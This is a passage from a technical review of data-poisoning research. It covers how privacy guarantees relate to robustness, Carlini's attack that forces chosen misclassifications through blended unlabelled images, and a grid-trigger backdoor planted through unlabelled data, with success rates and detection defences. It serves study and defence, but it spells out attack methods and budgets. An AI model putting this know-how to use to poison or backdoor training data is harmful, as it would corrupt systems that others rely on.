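The privacy guarantee can withstand a constant share of corrupted records only if p, the probability of failure on clean data, shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset. With 50 of 50,000 records corrupted and ε = 1, keeping the attacker's success probability below 1% requires p to be about 2 × 10^(−24). Checking this by training a model repeatedly would take far more than 10^20 runs, so it requires a mathematical proof about the procedure. Such proofs exist for estimating averages and similar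 statistics, but not for a deep network's answer on a given photograph.

Running an algorithm several times can ordinarily turn one that usually works into one that almost always works, but Georgiev and Hopkins point out that this naive repetition leaks privacy. Even in the best case, the owner can recognise a good result, and r runs fail only if every run fails. If a single run has failure probability p and privacy parameter ε, the failure probability for r runs falls to p^r, while the standard privacy guarantee loosens to rε. The number of records covered is then ln(1/p^r)/(rε) = ln(1/p)/ε, the same as for one run.

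A better-designed procedure can guarantee resistance to many more changed records at the same ε. Georgiev and Hopkins compare methods for estimating a long list of averages of which only s differ from zero. One of their efficient algorithms needs about (s² + ln(1/p))/(α²ε) records to reach an error of α. A simpler and faster one needs about s² · ln(1/p)/(α²ε), because it multiplies s² by ln(1/p) instead of adding them. With a million records, α = 0.1, s = 30 and ε = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, which may be large, the first algorithm can reach a p small enough to cover about 9,100 changed records, and the second about 11. The faster algorithm might withstand more than that, but its privacy guarantee doesn't establish it.

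δ is a more serious obstacle for neural networks. In the formula, kδ also grows by a factor of e^(kε). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula exceeds 1 at ten changed records even if the procedure never fails on clean data. To cover 50 records, δ would have to be below about 4 × 10^(−24), far less than the 0.00002 that Abadi and colleagues' recommendation allows. Georgiev and Hopkins also prove a version of their theorem for concentrated differential privacy, a related definition that describes Gaussian noise more closely than a single pair of ε and δ does.

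Fast algorithms may also be unable to achieve extremely small failure probabilities. Georgiev and Hopkins show this for learning parity functions, which output the product of a hidden subset of inputs, each +1 or −1. A slow private algorithm can make its failure probability very small with relatively few extra examples, but no polynomial-time private algorithm can match it unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (RP ≠ NP) is false. This is because a fast algorithm with a failure probability that small would automatically tolerate labels corrupted by poisoning, and learning parities from corrupted labels is known to be hard.

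Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, use the theorem in the same way. They study how to estimate an average with d components when the analyst already has a rough idea of the answer. A private algorithm without a time limit can come within about d/(εn) of the best non-private estimate, where n is the number of records. For a polynomial-time algorithm that fails with probability only about e^(−d), they give evidence that the gap cannot be much smaller than d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) n^(3/4)). With 100 components, 10,000 records and ε = 1, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two gaps are 0.01 and 0.03. The evidence relies on a heuristic about which problems are hard for fast algorithms, so it is weaker than a proof. If this limit holds, some of the protection in Georgiev and Hopkins' theorem requires less accurate estimates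 or more computing time.

### Robustness first, privacy second

A second line of work does the reverse and builds private estimators from robust ones. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) gives a general method that starts with any estimator that tolerates corrupted records. For each possible answer t, the method counts the fewest records that would have to change for the estimator to output t. It then chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·count/2). The result is private because changing one record alters each count by at most 1. Answers far from the truth require many changes, so the method rarely chooses them.

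When estimating a single number, under mild conditions, the best possible error of a private estimator is within a constant factor of the best possible error against an attacker who corrupts about ln(n)/ε records. For 50,000 records and ε = 1, that is about 11 records. The match requires failure probabilities that shrink as the dataset grows, and it weakens as the number of estimated quantities increases. It still suggests that privacy in these problems is nearly equivalent to resisting a few times 1/ε corrupted records, and that this level of resistance is not just an artifact of the group privacy argument.

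Asi and colleagues don't show how to run their construction efficiently. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found the same construction independently and made it run in polynomial time for some important cases, including estimating the mean and covariance of Gaussian data. Their private estimators also tolerate a nearly optimal share of corrupted records. An analyst can use this method to protect against corruption of a share of the data, but most of the protection has to come from the robust estimator. Lowering ε on an arbitrary private procedure until it protects against corruption of the same share would usually require far too much noise.

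When δ is above zero, the link between privacy and robustness also depends on whether the attacker adds or removes data. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) proves that if some (ε, δ)-private algorithm can learn a family of probability distributions from samples, then some algorithm can also learn it when an attacker adds data. The same is not always true when the attacker removes data. The algorithm that learns despite the added data need not be the private one.

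## Experiments on semi-supervised learning: forcing one chosen misclassification

Bridging a gap with unlabelled points also works on deep networks. Carlini tried it in 2021 on FixMatch and six other semi-supervised algorithms. With 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned (50 images on CIFAR-10), 67% of the main attacks made the trained network give a chosen photograph a chosen wrong label. According to Carlini, clean-label attacks with the same goal on fully labelled training sets need to poison 1% of the data, which would be 500 images.

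### How a label travels along a chain of images

The attacker picks a target photograph, x*, and the wrong label that it should receive. Suppose the target shows a dog and the attacker wants the model to call it a frog. The attacker finds one image that the victim has correctly labelled as a frog (the source, x′) and makes a series of blends between the two:

x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*

The formula averages the images pixel by pixel. At α = 0 the blend is the frog, at α = 1 it is the dog, and at α = 0.5 both are half visible. The attacker adds the whole series, including the two end points, to the unlabelled data. No image in the series has a label, so an inspector would find no false label to correct.

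Early in training, the model learns to recognise the labelled frog. Small changes to an image usually change a network's output only slightly, and training on shifted and flipped copies strengthens this tendency. The model therefore soon labels the first few blends "frog" too, since they look almost identical to the labelled frog. Once the model's confidence on one of these blends passes FixMatch's threshold, FixMatch gives that blend the pseudo-label "frog". Training on it raises the model's confidence that the next blend is a frog, until that blend passes the threshold too. If nothing interrupts the process, the model eventually labels the dog "frog".

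Carlini checked this explanation by saving the model's predictions on every poisoned image after each epoch, a fixed stretch of training. In the FixMatch run he plots, all the images started with a probability of about 10% for the attacker's label, as expected from an untrained network with ten classes. After ten epochs the model began to classify the source correctly. The blend at α = 0.25 followed, then the later blends, and the target began to change at epoch 80. By the end of training every poisoned image had the attacker's label. This order would be hard to explain if the blends had no influence on one another.

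The spacing of the blends provides further evidence. Carlini compared eleven ways of distributing them along the path, using FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. The best placed the blends three times as densely near the source (the frog) as near the target (the dog). With 50 images, neighbouring blends differ in α by about 0.013 at the source end and 0.04 at the target end. This arrangement succeeded in seven of eight attempts, while uniform spacing succeeded in four.

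A distribution that thinned out sharply towards the target failed all eight times. With 50 images, about 19 out of 20 such paths would have no intermediate blend beyond α = 0.9, and the label tended to stop at about that point. When there were too few blends near the source, the label usually stalled close to the start, but whenever it got past α = 0.25 it went all the way to the target. At a budget of 0.5% the spacing mattered much less, and each of the eleven distributions succeeded at least six times out of eight.

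### Success rates on three datasets

Besides CIFAR-10, the experiments used SVHN, a set of 604,388 photographs of house numbers, and STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled images. STL-10 comes closest to realistic conditions because its labelled and unlabelled images have slightly different origins. The victim had 40 labels on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1,000 on STL-10. For each attempt, Carlini chose a source, a target and a wrong label at random and trained a network with 1.4 million parameters on the poisoned data. One FixMatch run took 20 hours of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10, so Carlini made only eight attempts in most settings.

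| Algorithm | Dataset | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| FixMatch | SVHN | 7/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| FixMatch | STL-10 | 6/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| UDA | CIFAR-10 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| UDA | SVHN | 5/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 |
| MixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 8/8 |
| MixMatch | SVHN | 4/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| MixMatch | STL-10 | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |
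| All | | 43/64 (67%) | 52/64 (81%) | 58/64 (91%) |

Very few of these successes happened by chance. Even a poor model that misclassifies 30% of test images would give a random image a particular wrong label only about 3% of the time, if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The poisoned models also kept their normal accuracy on other images.

In these figures, an attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the exact image the attacker put into the training data. The attacker must therefore have the target image before the victim collects the data. This suits someone who wants a particular picture to get past a content filter. It is less useful to someone who wants the filter to miss a new photograph of the same object, and the success rates don't cover that case.

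### What eight attempts can show

Seven successes out of eight is an 88% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 99.7%. Even eight out of eight is compatible with a true rate as low as 63%. Two tables in Carlini's paper include the same setting, MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% poison, but one reports 4/8 successes and the other 6/8. He used the same random images within each table but apparently not across tables, so a gap of this size may come from the choice of images alone.

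Eight attempts are still enough to show that the attack works. If its true success rate were 10%, seven or more successes out of eight would happen less than once in a million experiments. But the eight attempts in one cell of the table are too few to distinguish a method that fails 60% of the time from one that fails 80% of the time. The comparison between FixMatch and MixMatch is more reliable because it uses many cells. Over the whole table, 67 of 72 attacks succeeded against FixMatch and 50 of 72 against MixMatch, and MixMatch did at least as well as FixMatch in every column.

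Reusing images helps with comparisons like this one because both algorithms face the same easy and hard targets. However, it makes the pooled figure of 67% less certain, since the 64 attempts involve far fewer than 64 independent choices of images. There is also a selection effect, because the spacing of the blends was the best of eleven in a test with eight attempts each, and the best result in such a test is usually partly due to luck. The effect is probably small, since results for FixMatch were similar on SVHN and STL-10, where no such selection took place.

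To get a larger sample, Carlini trained 1,600 FixMatch models on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of 40 source images and 40 targets. To reduce the computation, he removed half the unlabelled images, kept the poison at 0.1% of what remained (about 25 images), and trained for a quarter of the usual number of epochs. The attack succeeded 51% of the time, down from more than 80%. He attributes the drop to the reduced training, which is plausible because the target's label changes late in a run.

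The sources and the targets each include four images from every class, so 160 of the 1,600 pairs have a source and a target of the same class, which leaves no misclassification to force. If the 51% success rate counts those pairs as successes, the rate for the other pairs is about 46%.

Success varied widely between images. Attacks that aimed for the label "bird" or "cat" succeeded about 85% of the time, and those that aimed for "horse" succeeded 25% of the time. Some targets almost never received the wrong label, whichever source the attacker used, and some sources worked on nearly every target. Carlini tried several explanations, but none worked. The average success rate may therefore be a poor guide for an attacker with one particular photograph in mind. Because of this variation, a random draw of eight pairs can also easily contain too many easy images or too many hard ones.

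### Fifty images or 0.1%?

The budgets in the table are shares of the unlabelled data, so 0.1% is 50 images on CIFAR-10, 100 on STL-10 and about 600 on SVHN. FixMatch was about equally vulnerable on all three, with seven, six and seven successes. These results do not establish that only the share matters, because the datasets also differ in their subjects, in image size and, for STL-10, in the number of labels. For example, the house numbers in SVHN could be harder to poison, and the roughly 550 extra images compared with CIFAR-10 might make up for that.

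The design can't settle this because the number of poisoned images and their share of the data always rise together within each dataset. A better experiment would insert the same 50 images into larger and larger amounts of clean data, with everything else fixed. The run of 1,600 models used a smaller dataset, but it also changed the training time.

Both the number of blends and their share of the unlabelled data probably matter. The size of the gaps between neighbouring blends depends only on the number, and the label has to spread across every gap. The share determines how often the model trains on the blends. FixMatch draws 448 unlabelled images at each step, so at 0.1% it draws a poisoned image about once every two steps. If the clean data grew tenfold and the attacker still had 50 images, this would fall to about once every 22 steps. Carlini found that inserting the same image twice worked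 better than inserting it once, which suggests that exposure matters, because the model trains on the image twice as often. A victim with more data might also train for longer, which would restore some of that exposure.

Whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset matters a lot for web-scale data. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a study by Carlini and co-authors showing that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains. That share, about 40,000 images, is a tenth of the smallest that Carlini tested in 2021, but it contains several times as many images as any of those attacks used. So 40,000 images would be more than enough to make a model misclassify one chosen photograph if success depends on the number, but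 might be too few if it depends on the share.

### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini claims that better semi-supervised algorithms are more vulnerable. He compared seven of them on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 0.2% poison, training ten models for each. Attacks on FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch succeeded more than 80% of the time. Attacks rarely succeeded on the other four algorithms, which were older and at most about 60% accurate, and never succeeded on one of them, Mean Teacher.

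Carlini then weakened the three newer algorithms by using a slightly smaller network and fewer training steps, which lowered their accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The attack worked less often on these weaker versions. He hypothesizes that better methods extract more meaning from the unlabelled data, including the attacker's part. If so, progress in semi-supervised learning would make models more vulnerable to this attack.

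Carlini acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed an attack that suits the recent algorithms, since he worked mainly with those. He thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple. That argument is only partly convincing, because he tuned the spacing of the blends on FixMatch.

Another weakness of the handicap test is that cutting the number of training steps could protect the target directly, whatever it does to the model's accuracy. In the plotted run, the label didn't reach the target until epoch 80, so a shorter run may end before the label has travelled the whole path. The 1,600 shortened runs also suggest this. A better test would lower the accuracy without changing the training time.

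More labels also make a model more accurate, and here the relation runs in the other direction. With 0.1% poison, the attacks on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Algorithm | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| UDA | 5/8 | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| FixMatch | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |

With more labels, attack successes against MixMatch and UDA together fell from 10 out of 16 to 3 out of 16. Carlini explains that a model with more labels has less to infer. FixMatch didn't benefit, and on SVHN extra labels made little difference to any of the three algorithms. The claim linking accuracy to vulnerability is therefore about which algorithm the victim uses, and doesn't mean that every accurate model is vulnerable. An owner who can afford more labels should probably buy them, but one who uses FixMatch can't count on them for protection.

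Other kinds of bad data show no consistent pattern. *Phantom* (Knauer, Rieger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that lowers the model's overall accuracy. The attacker lays faint copies of images from the victim's labelled set over unlabelled pictures of other classes, so that the model guesses the label from the overlay. With 5% of CIFAR-10's unlabelled images poisoned, FixMatch started with the highest accuracy and lost the least, falling from 89% to 84%. UDA fell from 80% to 69% and MixMatch from 75% to 65%. With half the images poisoned and a more visible overlay, FixMatch lost the most, ending at 36%.

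Results differ again when the contamination is accidental rather than an attack. *C-Score* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mixed unrelated pictures into CIFAR-10's unlabelled data. When half the data came from CIFAR-100, a collection of other everyday objects and animals, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 71% to 63%. FlexMatch, a newer algorithm that adapts the confidence threshold to each class, started higher, at 79%, and fell further, to 64%. None of these experiments measured whether one chosen image received a chosen label, so they neither confirm nor refute Carlini's claim, but they make it harder to treat the link between accuracy and vulnerability as a general law of semi-supervised learning.

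### Attacks with less knowledge, better disguises or a known starting model

The main attack starts from an image that the victim has labelled. If 40 of 50,000 images are labelled, an attacker who picks one at random has a 0.08% chance of finding a labelled one. Carlini suggests that attackers might learn which image is labelled from a data leak or by extracting it from an earlier model. Some victims take their labelled examples from public datasets, which would make a labelled image much easier to guess.

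Without a labelled image, the simplest approach is to start the chain from any unlabelled picture of a frog. The source and the target then ended up with the same label, but unexpectedly it was usually neither "frog" nor "dog". Somewhere along the path, a blend looked enough like a third class, such as "cat", to pass the confidence threshold first, and that label then spread in both directions.

Carlini then connected the source to several other images through further chains of blends, which made the model more likely to label the source correctly. Across three algorithms and two datasets, the improved attack succeeded in 17 of 48 attempts with a budget of 0.5% and 24 of 48 with a budget of 1%. So an attacker without a known label succeeded less often than the main attack, even with ten times the budget (500 images instead of 50 on CIFAR-10).

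Every one of these attacks made the model misclassify the target, but an attacker who wants a dog classified as a frog gets that label only half the time. If the attacker only wants the model not to recognise the dog, the attack succeeds every time, and it doesn't require knowing any training labels.

Another limitation of the main attack is that its images look strange. A person could discard a blend of a frog and a dog without knowing anything about either animal, which takes less effort than labelling. Carlini therefore replaced the pixel blends with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic pictures from lists of numbers. The attacker finds the lists that come closest to reproducing the source and the target, moves gradually from one list to the other, and generates a picture at each step. For example, a good GAN produces a face looking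 straight ahead at the midpoint between two faces turned in opposite directions. A GAN can rarely reproduce a given photograph exactly, so the attacker adds a short series of ordinary pixel blends at each end to connect the generated pictures to the real source and target.

Nine of ten such attacks succeeded at a budget of 1%. Carlini attributes the slightly lower success rate to the less direct path. He gives no figures for this variant at 0.1%, so it is unclear how much the disguise weakens the attack. The attacker also had the considerable advantage of a GAN already trained on CIFAR-10, the victim's own dataset.

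In the last variant, the victim starts from an existing model and trains it further. Carlini trained a model on half the unlabelled data and gave its parameters to the attacker, who could search for a tiny alteration of the target photograph, a dog, that this model already classified as a frog. With the altered photograph as the source, the label has to spread only a very short distance to the target, and the attacker no longer needs a labelled image.

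The attacker then poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and training resumed on the other half. Eight of ten attacks succeeded. Carlini calls this more effective than the main attack and reports that the target's label changed very quickly, but the 80% success rate is no better than the main attack's seven out of eight against FixMatch. The attacker must also have the exact parameters from which the victim starts, as with a model that anyone can download.

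### Five ideas that did not improve the attack

Carlini also reports five attempts to strengthen the attack that failed, which is useful because authors so often leave such results out.

In one, he tried to compute the best positions for the blends instead of choosing among eleven distributions by experiment. One search added blends one at a time where the label stopped spreading. Another started with 500 blends and removed them for as long as the attack still worked. Both ended up needing more images than a simple regular spacing. How useful a blend is depends on all the others, so a search that changes one at a time gets stuck at an arrangement that no single change improves.

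Another idea was to build several paths from different labelled images to the same target, in case one broke. For a fixed number of images, a single path was always better. In a deep network, splitting 50 images among five paths leaves ten for each and makes every gap five times as wide. In label propagation, by contrast, an attacker may need several parallel paths.

Carlini tried adding random noise to the blends so that neighbouring ones wouldn't become identical after rounding. Small amounts made no difference, and larger amounts hurt the attack. Letting the attacker also insert one correctly labelled image gave no advantage over choosing a good source. Carlini found no way to make stalled attacks succeed and doesn't know why they stall. In these runs, the label spread along only part of the path, sometimes 90% of it, and the model's predictions stopped changing after a certain point in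 training.

The attack is still fairly crude. For a defender, the risk is that somebody may well improve it, and the advantage is that an attacker today has to train many models to predict whether a given photograph will make the attack easy or hard.

### Finding the poisoned images

Carlini considers existing defences poorly suited to semi-supervised learning. Training the finished model further on clean data is one defence, but an owner who chose semi-supervised learning for lack of labels is unlikely to have a large, clean dataset. He expects differentially private training to stop only attacks that insert a handful of images. He therefore developed defences that flag suspicious images for a person to review or a program to delete.

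Pixel blends are easy to find. If each image is treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, any three images from the same chain lie on a straight line, which clean photographs almost never do. A trial-and-error search found the poisoned images in less than ten minutes on a GPU. This doesn't work for the GAN images because they don't lie on a line.

A broader method is clustering. Neighbouring images in a chain look much more alike than two ordinary photographs, so a clustering program tends to put the whole chain into one large cluster. Deleting the largest cluster stopped the attack. But Carlini measured similarity by the distance between pixel values, and an attacker can make that distance large by shifting each blend a few pixels or changing its colours slightly. The images would still look alike to a person and probably to the model. The defender could switch to a better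 measure, and the attacker could then adapt again.

His second defence avoids this problem by tracking how the model's predictions change during training. In ordinary data, many other images each have a slight effect on a photograph's pseudo-label. The pseudo-label of a blend in the middle of a chain depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain, so when the prediction for one blend changes, the prediction for the next should soon change in a similar way.

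After each epoch k, the program records Δ_k(u), the change in the model's probabilities for every unlabelled image u since the previous epoch. For two images u and v, the score is

Influence(u, v) = Σ_k ‖Δ_k(u) − Δ_(k+1)(v)‖²

plus a last term that compares the predictions themselves near the end of training. The sum is small if v tends to repeat whatever u did one epoch earlier, so, confusingly, a low score means a strong influence. The program averages the scores for the five images with the strongest influence on each image. (Any number between two and ten gives similar results.)

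On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, 40 labels and 0.2% poison, clean images scored about 0.02 on average, while all the poisoned images scored below 0.0002. The threshold for separating them therefore did not need fine tuning, and Carlini reports equally clear separation for every task he tried, including MixMatch and SVHN. The method found all the poisoned images even when an attack had failed to change the target's label. In that case it also flagged about 0.1% of the clean images, or about 50 on CIFAR-10, but deleting them did not measurably reduce accuracy.

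The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of each other. This makes sense, because a model's predictions for two copies of the same photograph rise and fall together. The duplication also explains why losing a few such images does no harm.

The owner has to train once on the poisoned data to collect the scores, then delete the suspicious images and train again. For a FixMatch model on STL-10, the second run would take another five days or more. The comparisons also take a lot of computation for large collections. CIFAR-10 has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of images, and a collection of a billion images has 10^18, so an owner of that much data would need a method that doesn't compare every pair.

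This defence works impressively well against the attacks in the paper, but those attacks were not designed to evade it. It relies on the poisoned images depending almost entirely on one another. An attacker who knew this would look for a chain of poisoned images that also depend on clean ones, and nobody knows how much less effective such a chain would be. Carlini expects that future attacks will probably defeat the defence.

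### Later tests

The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, yet nobody seems to have published an independent replication of its targeted attack or an attack designed to evade the monitoring defence. More recent defences for semi-supervised learning, such as *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) and *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lee, 2025), target backdoors.

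Knauer and colleagues came closest to a peer-reviewed replication. They implemented Carlini's blends to compare with their own attack and poisoned 10% of a UDA model's unlabelled data, a hundred times Carlini's smallest budget. The model's accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 79.6% without poison, a difference well within the usual variation between training runs. This agrees with Carlini's observation that the attack leaves overall accuracy intact. But they were testing whether the blends would damage the model as a whole, and they didn't measure how often a chosen target received the chosen label.

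An informal, undated GitHub project, *Poisoning unlabeled Dataset for Semi Supervised Learning*, applied the idea to handwritten digits with an older algorithm, the Ladder Network. The goal was to make the model classify every 4 as a 9. The model misclassified 2.7% of the 4s as 9s without poison, 3.1% with 1% poison, and 47.6% with 3% poison. Overall accuracy fell from 95% to 89% at the highest poisoning budget. Changing the label of a whole class is a different and presumably harder task than changing the label of a single image, so these results are weak evidence about single-image attacks.

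A related attack appeared slightly earlier in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) also relies on labels spreading from labelled images to similar unlabelled ones. The attack targets an image from the labelled set, whereas Carlini targets images that the victim has never labelled.

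The largest gap is that all the main experiments trained a small network from scratch, while many practitioners now start from a large network that someone else trained on a huge, varied set of images. The variant with a known starting model only partly covers this case, because that model had already been trained on the same ten classes from the same dataset.

*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) compares FixMatch and some of its successors on two such large networks, without any poisoning. In one comparison, on satellite images with one label per class, FixMatch was less accurate than training on the labels alone (51% against 59%), but with two labels per class it was more accurate (80% against 72%). Unlabelled data can therefore lower accuracy in one setting and raise it in another even when nobody has tampered with it, so success rates from a network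 with 1.4 million parameters are a weak basis for predicting how often the attack would work on these models.

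## Experiments on semi-supervised learning: planting a backdoor through unlabelled data

Carlini's attack changes how the model classifies one photograph that the attacker already has. A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can add the trigger to any photograph later, including ones taken after training. Planting a backdoor is easy when the training set is labelled. The attacker puts a small pattern, the trigger, on some pictures and labels them all "horse", and the model learns to associate the pattern with "horse".

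An attacker who controls only unlabelled pictures has two problems. The model assigns the pseudo-labels, so the attacker has to get it to predict "horse" for nearly every picture with the pattern. The model also trains on strongly distorted copies, and the distortions can cut out or ruin the pattern.

### DeHiB and the re-test

DeHiB (Deep Hidden Backdoor), which Yan, Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, was an early attempt to solve the pseudo-label problem. It uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a model misclassify an image. According to *Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023), the attacker trains a model on the victim's labelled data and uses it to compute a perturbation that makes pictures of any class look like the attacker's class. The attacker then adds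 the trigger to the perturbed pictures and puts them in the unlabelled data. If the perturbation also works on the victim's model, all these pictures receive the same pseudo-label, and the trigger is the easiest feature for the model to associate with that label.

DeHiB assumes that the attacker can read the victim's labelled data. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they re-tested the attack with a random sample of CIFAR-10 of the same size instead. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, DeHiB's success rate was between 0.9% and 1.2% against five algorithms. This is no better than chance, because a model with 91% accuracy whose errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes would put about 1% of pictures from other classes into the attacker's class without any attack.

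Shejwalkar and colleagues report a success rate of 0% even with 20 times as much poison, and in their preprint they call the rate negligible with 10% of the data poisoned. When they gave the attacker the labelled data, DeHiB succeeded 11% to 36% of the time, so the lack of labelled data explains only part of the failure.

The main cause seems to be that perturbations are fragile. In one example, the attacker altered an airplane, a car and a bird so that the model classified all three as horses. After a random crop, the model labelled them as a ship, a cat and a cat. The trigger then appeared alongside several different labels, so the model learned to ignore it.

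### Losing the label or losing the trigger

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried attacks designed for labelled training sets. Clean-label BadNets puts four small, bright squares on pictures of the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to predict. Narcissus also uses pictures of the target class, but its trigger is a perturbation computed to make a model more confident in that class. A third attack, label-consistent, works much like DeHiB but perturbs only pictures of the target class. The label-consistent attack succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on CIFAR-10.

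Their experiments with ordinary labelled training help explain these failures. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, and the last row shows the grid trigger they eventually chose.

| Trigger | Labelled training | Labelled training with strong distortions | FixMatch, unlabelled poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small squares | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Narcissus | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
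| Grid over the whole image | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

The budget was 0.2% of the training data, except that the squares had 5% in the two labelled experiments.

The squares fail under strong distortions even when the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, because cropping or blanking out part of a picture often removes the square. Narcissus works despite the distortions if its pictures are labelled, but fails when the model has to guess the labels. In one example, after cropping, the model mistook three horses with the Narcissus pattern for a deer, a cat and a bird. Shejwalkar and colleagues also attribute the failure to cropping damaging the trigger, but the 99.5% result suggests this matters much less than the wrong pseudo-labels.

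From these failures they drew three conditions for a successful backdoor:

1. The poisoned pictures should come from the target class, so that the model labels them correctly without help.
2. The trigger should cover the whole image, so that no crop can remove it.
3. The trigger should withstand noise and repeat itself, so that any surviving part still works.

The evidence for repetition is the weakest. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested three other patterns that covered the whole image, and all three failed. They present these patterns as non-repeating, yet describe two of them, a ramp and a wave, as somewhat repetitive. Repetition evidently isn't enough, and some other property of the grid may matter more.

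### How the model comes to rely on the grid

The final attack requires neither optimisation nor training a model first. The attacker takes pictures of the target class, brightens a regular grid of pixels in each by a fixed amount, and adds them to the unlabelled data. Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the grid changes a pixel by at most 20 of 255 brightness levels, or about 8%.

Suppose the target class is "horse". Early in training, the model learns from the clean labelled images what horses look like, so it correctly gives the poisoned pictures of horses the pseudo-label "horse". It then trains on these pictures, which all contain the same grid, while the horses differ in colour, pose and background. The grid is much easier to learn, so the model starts to use it. When the attacker later puts the grid on a picture of a truck, the model classifies it as a horse.

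Shejwalkar and colleagues checked this account by following the poisoned pictures during training. With FixMatch, the average pseudo-label of these pictures moved towards 7, the number for "horse", and the attack's success rate rose after a delay. An average of class numbers is an odd measure, because a mixture of frogs (6) and ships (8) would also average 7. They also checked ReMixMatch, which extends MixMatch with strong distortions and a correction that keeps any one class from dominating the predictions. This check is more convincing because it tracked the model's confidence in "horse" directly. That confidence also rose before the attack began to work.

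Because of this order of events, a good model helps the attacker. If the victim's model couldn't recognise horses, it would give the poisoned pictures many different labels, and the backdoor would fail for the same reason DeHiB did.

### Results on four datasets

The main experiments covered five algorithms and four datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. The table gives the attack success rates.

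| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

The budget was 0.2%, or 0.1% for UDA on CIFAR-10. The figures are medians of five runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and three on STL-10, but those for CIFAR-100 come from single runs. MixMatch had far more labels than the other algorithms on most datasets (4,000 against 100 on CIFAR-10), so the rows don't show which algorithm is most vulnerable.

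The grid trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations and about half the time in the other four, although Shejwalkar and colleagues write at one point that it exceeded 80% in all cases. Even a 50% success rate is a serious problem for the model's owner. Two of the four weaker results were against FlexMatch, on SVHN and STL-10, but Wang and colleagues attacked it with a different trigger and succeeded 86% of the time on SVHN and 76% on STL-10.

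Wang and colleagues also partly replicated the grid attack. They couldn't obtain its code, so they rebuilt it from the published description. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 93.8% of the time against FixMatch and 90.1% against FlexMatch, slightly more often than in the original experiments, although they used 4,000 labels.

The victim would be unlikely to notice the attack from the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that the grid gives the model an extra signal for learning the target class. But accuracy on that class, which makes up a tenth of the test set, rose by only 0.1 points, so it can't account for an overall rise of 2.4 points. Ordinary variation between training runs seems a more likely explanation.

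### What the attacker needs

Both the preprint and the published version describe the 0.2% sometimes as a share of the unlabelled data and sometimes as a share of all the training data. The preprint mostly settles this by giving the numbers of images, which are 100 each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 150 for SVHN and 200 for STL-10. For the two CIFAR datasets, 100 is exactly 0.2% of all 50,000 training images. The two readings differ most for MixMatch on CIFAR-100, where 10,000 images have labels and 100 images would be 0.25% of the other 40,000.

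The poisoned share of the target class is more informative, because all the poison comes from that class. Wang and colleagues point out that 0.2% of the dataset is 2% of one class in CIFAR-10 but 20% in CIFAR-100. This may be why the attack did so well on CIFAR-100, where a grid of only 10 brightness levels was enough against FixMatch.

Shejwalkar and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the attacker knows. In the introduction, they describe an attacker who knows nothing about the training algorithm, which contradicts their own threat model. The experiments fit the threat model better. On CIFAR-10, the grid had a brightness of 30 levels for MixMatch and ReMixMatch and 20 for the other three algorithms, and an attacker who didn't know the algorithm couldn't have matched the brightness to it. It is unclear how much the attack's success would drop if the brightness were the same for all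 five.

Under the threat model, the attacker also has no data from the true distribution, but the poisoned pictures in the experiments are images from the benchmark datasets with a grid added. A real attacker could easily find photographs of horses, but they might differ from the victim's in style or resolution, and the model might label them less reliably.

### When more poison works less well

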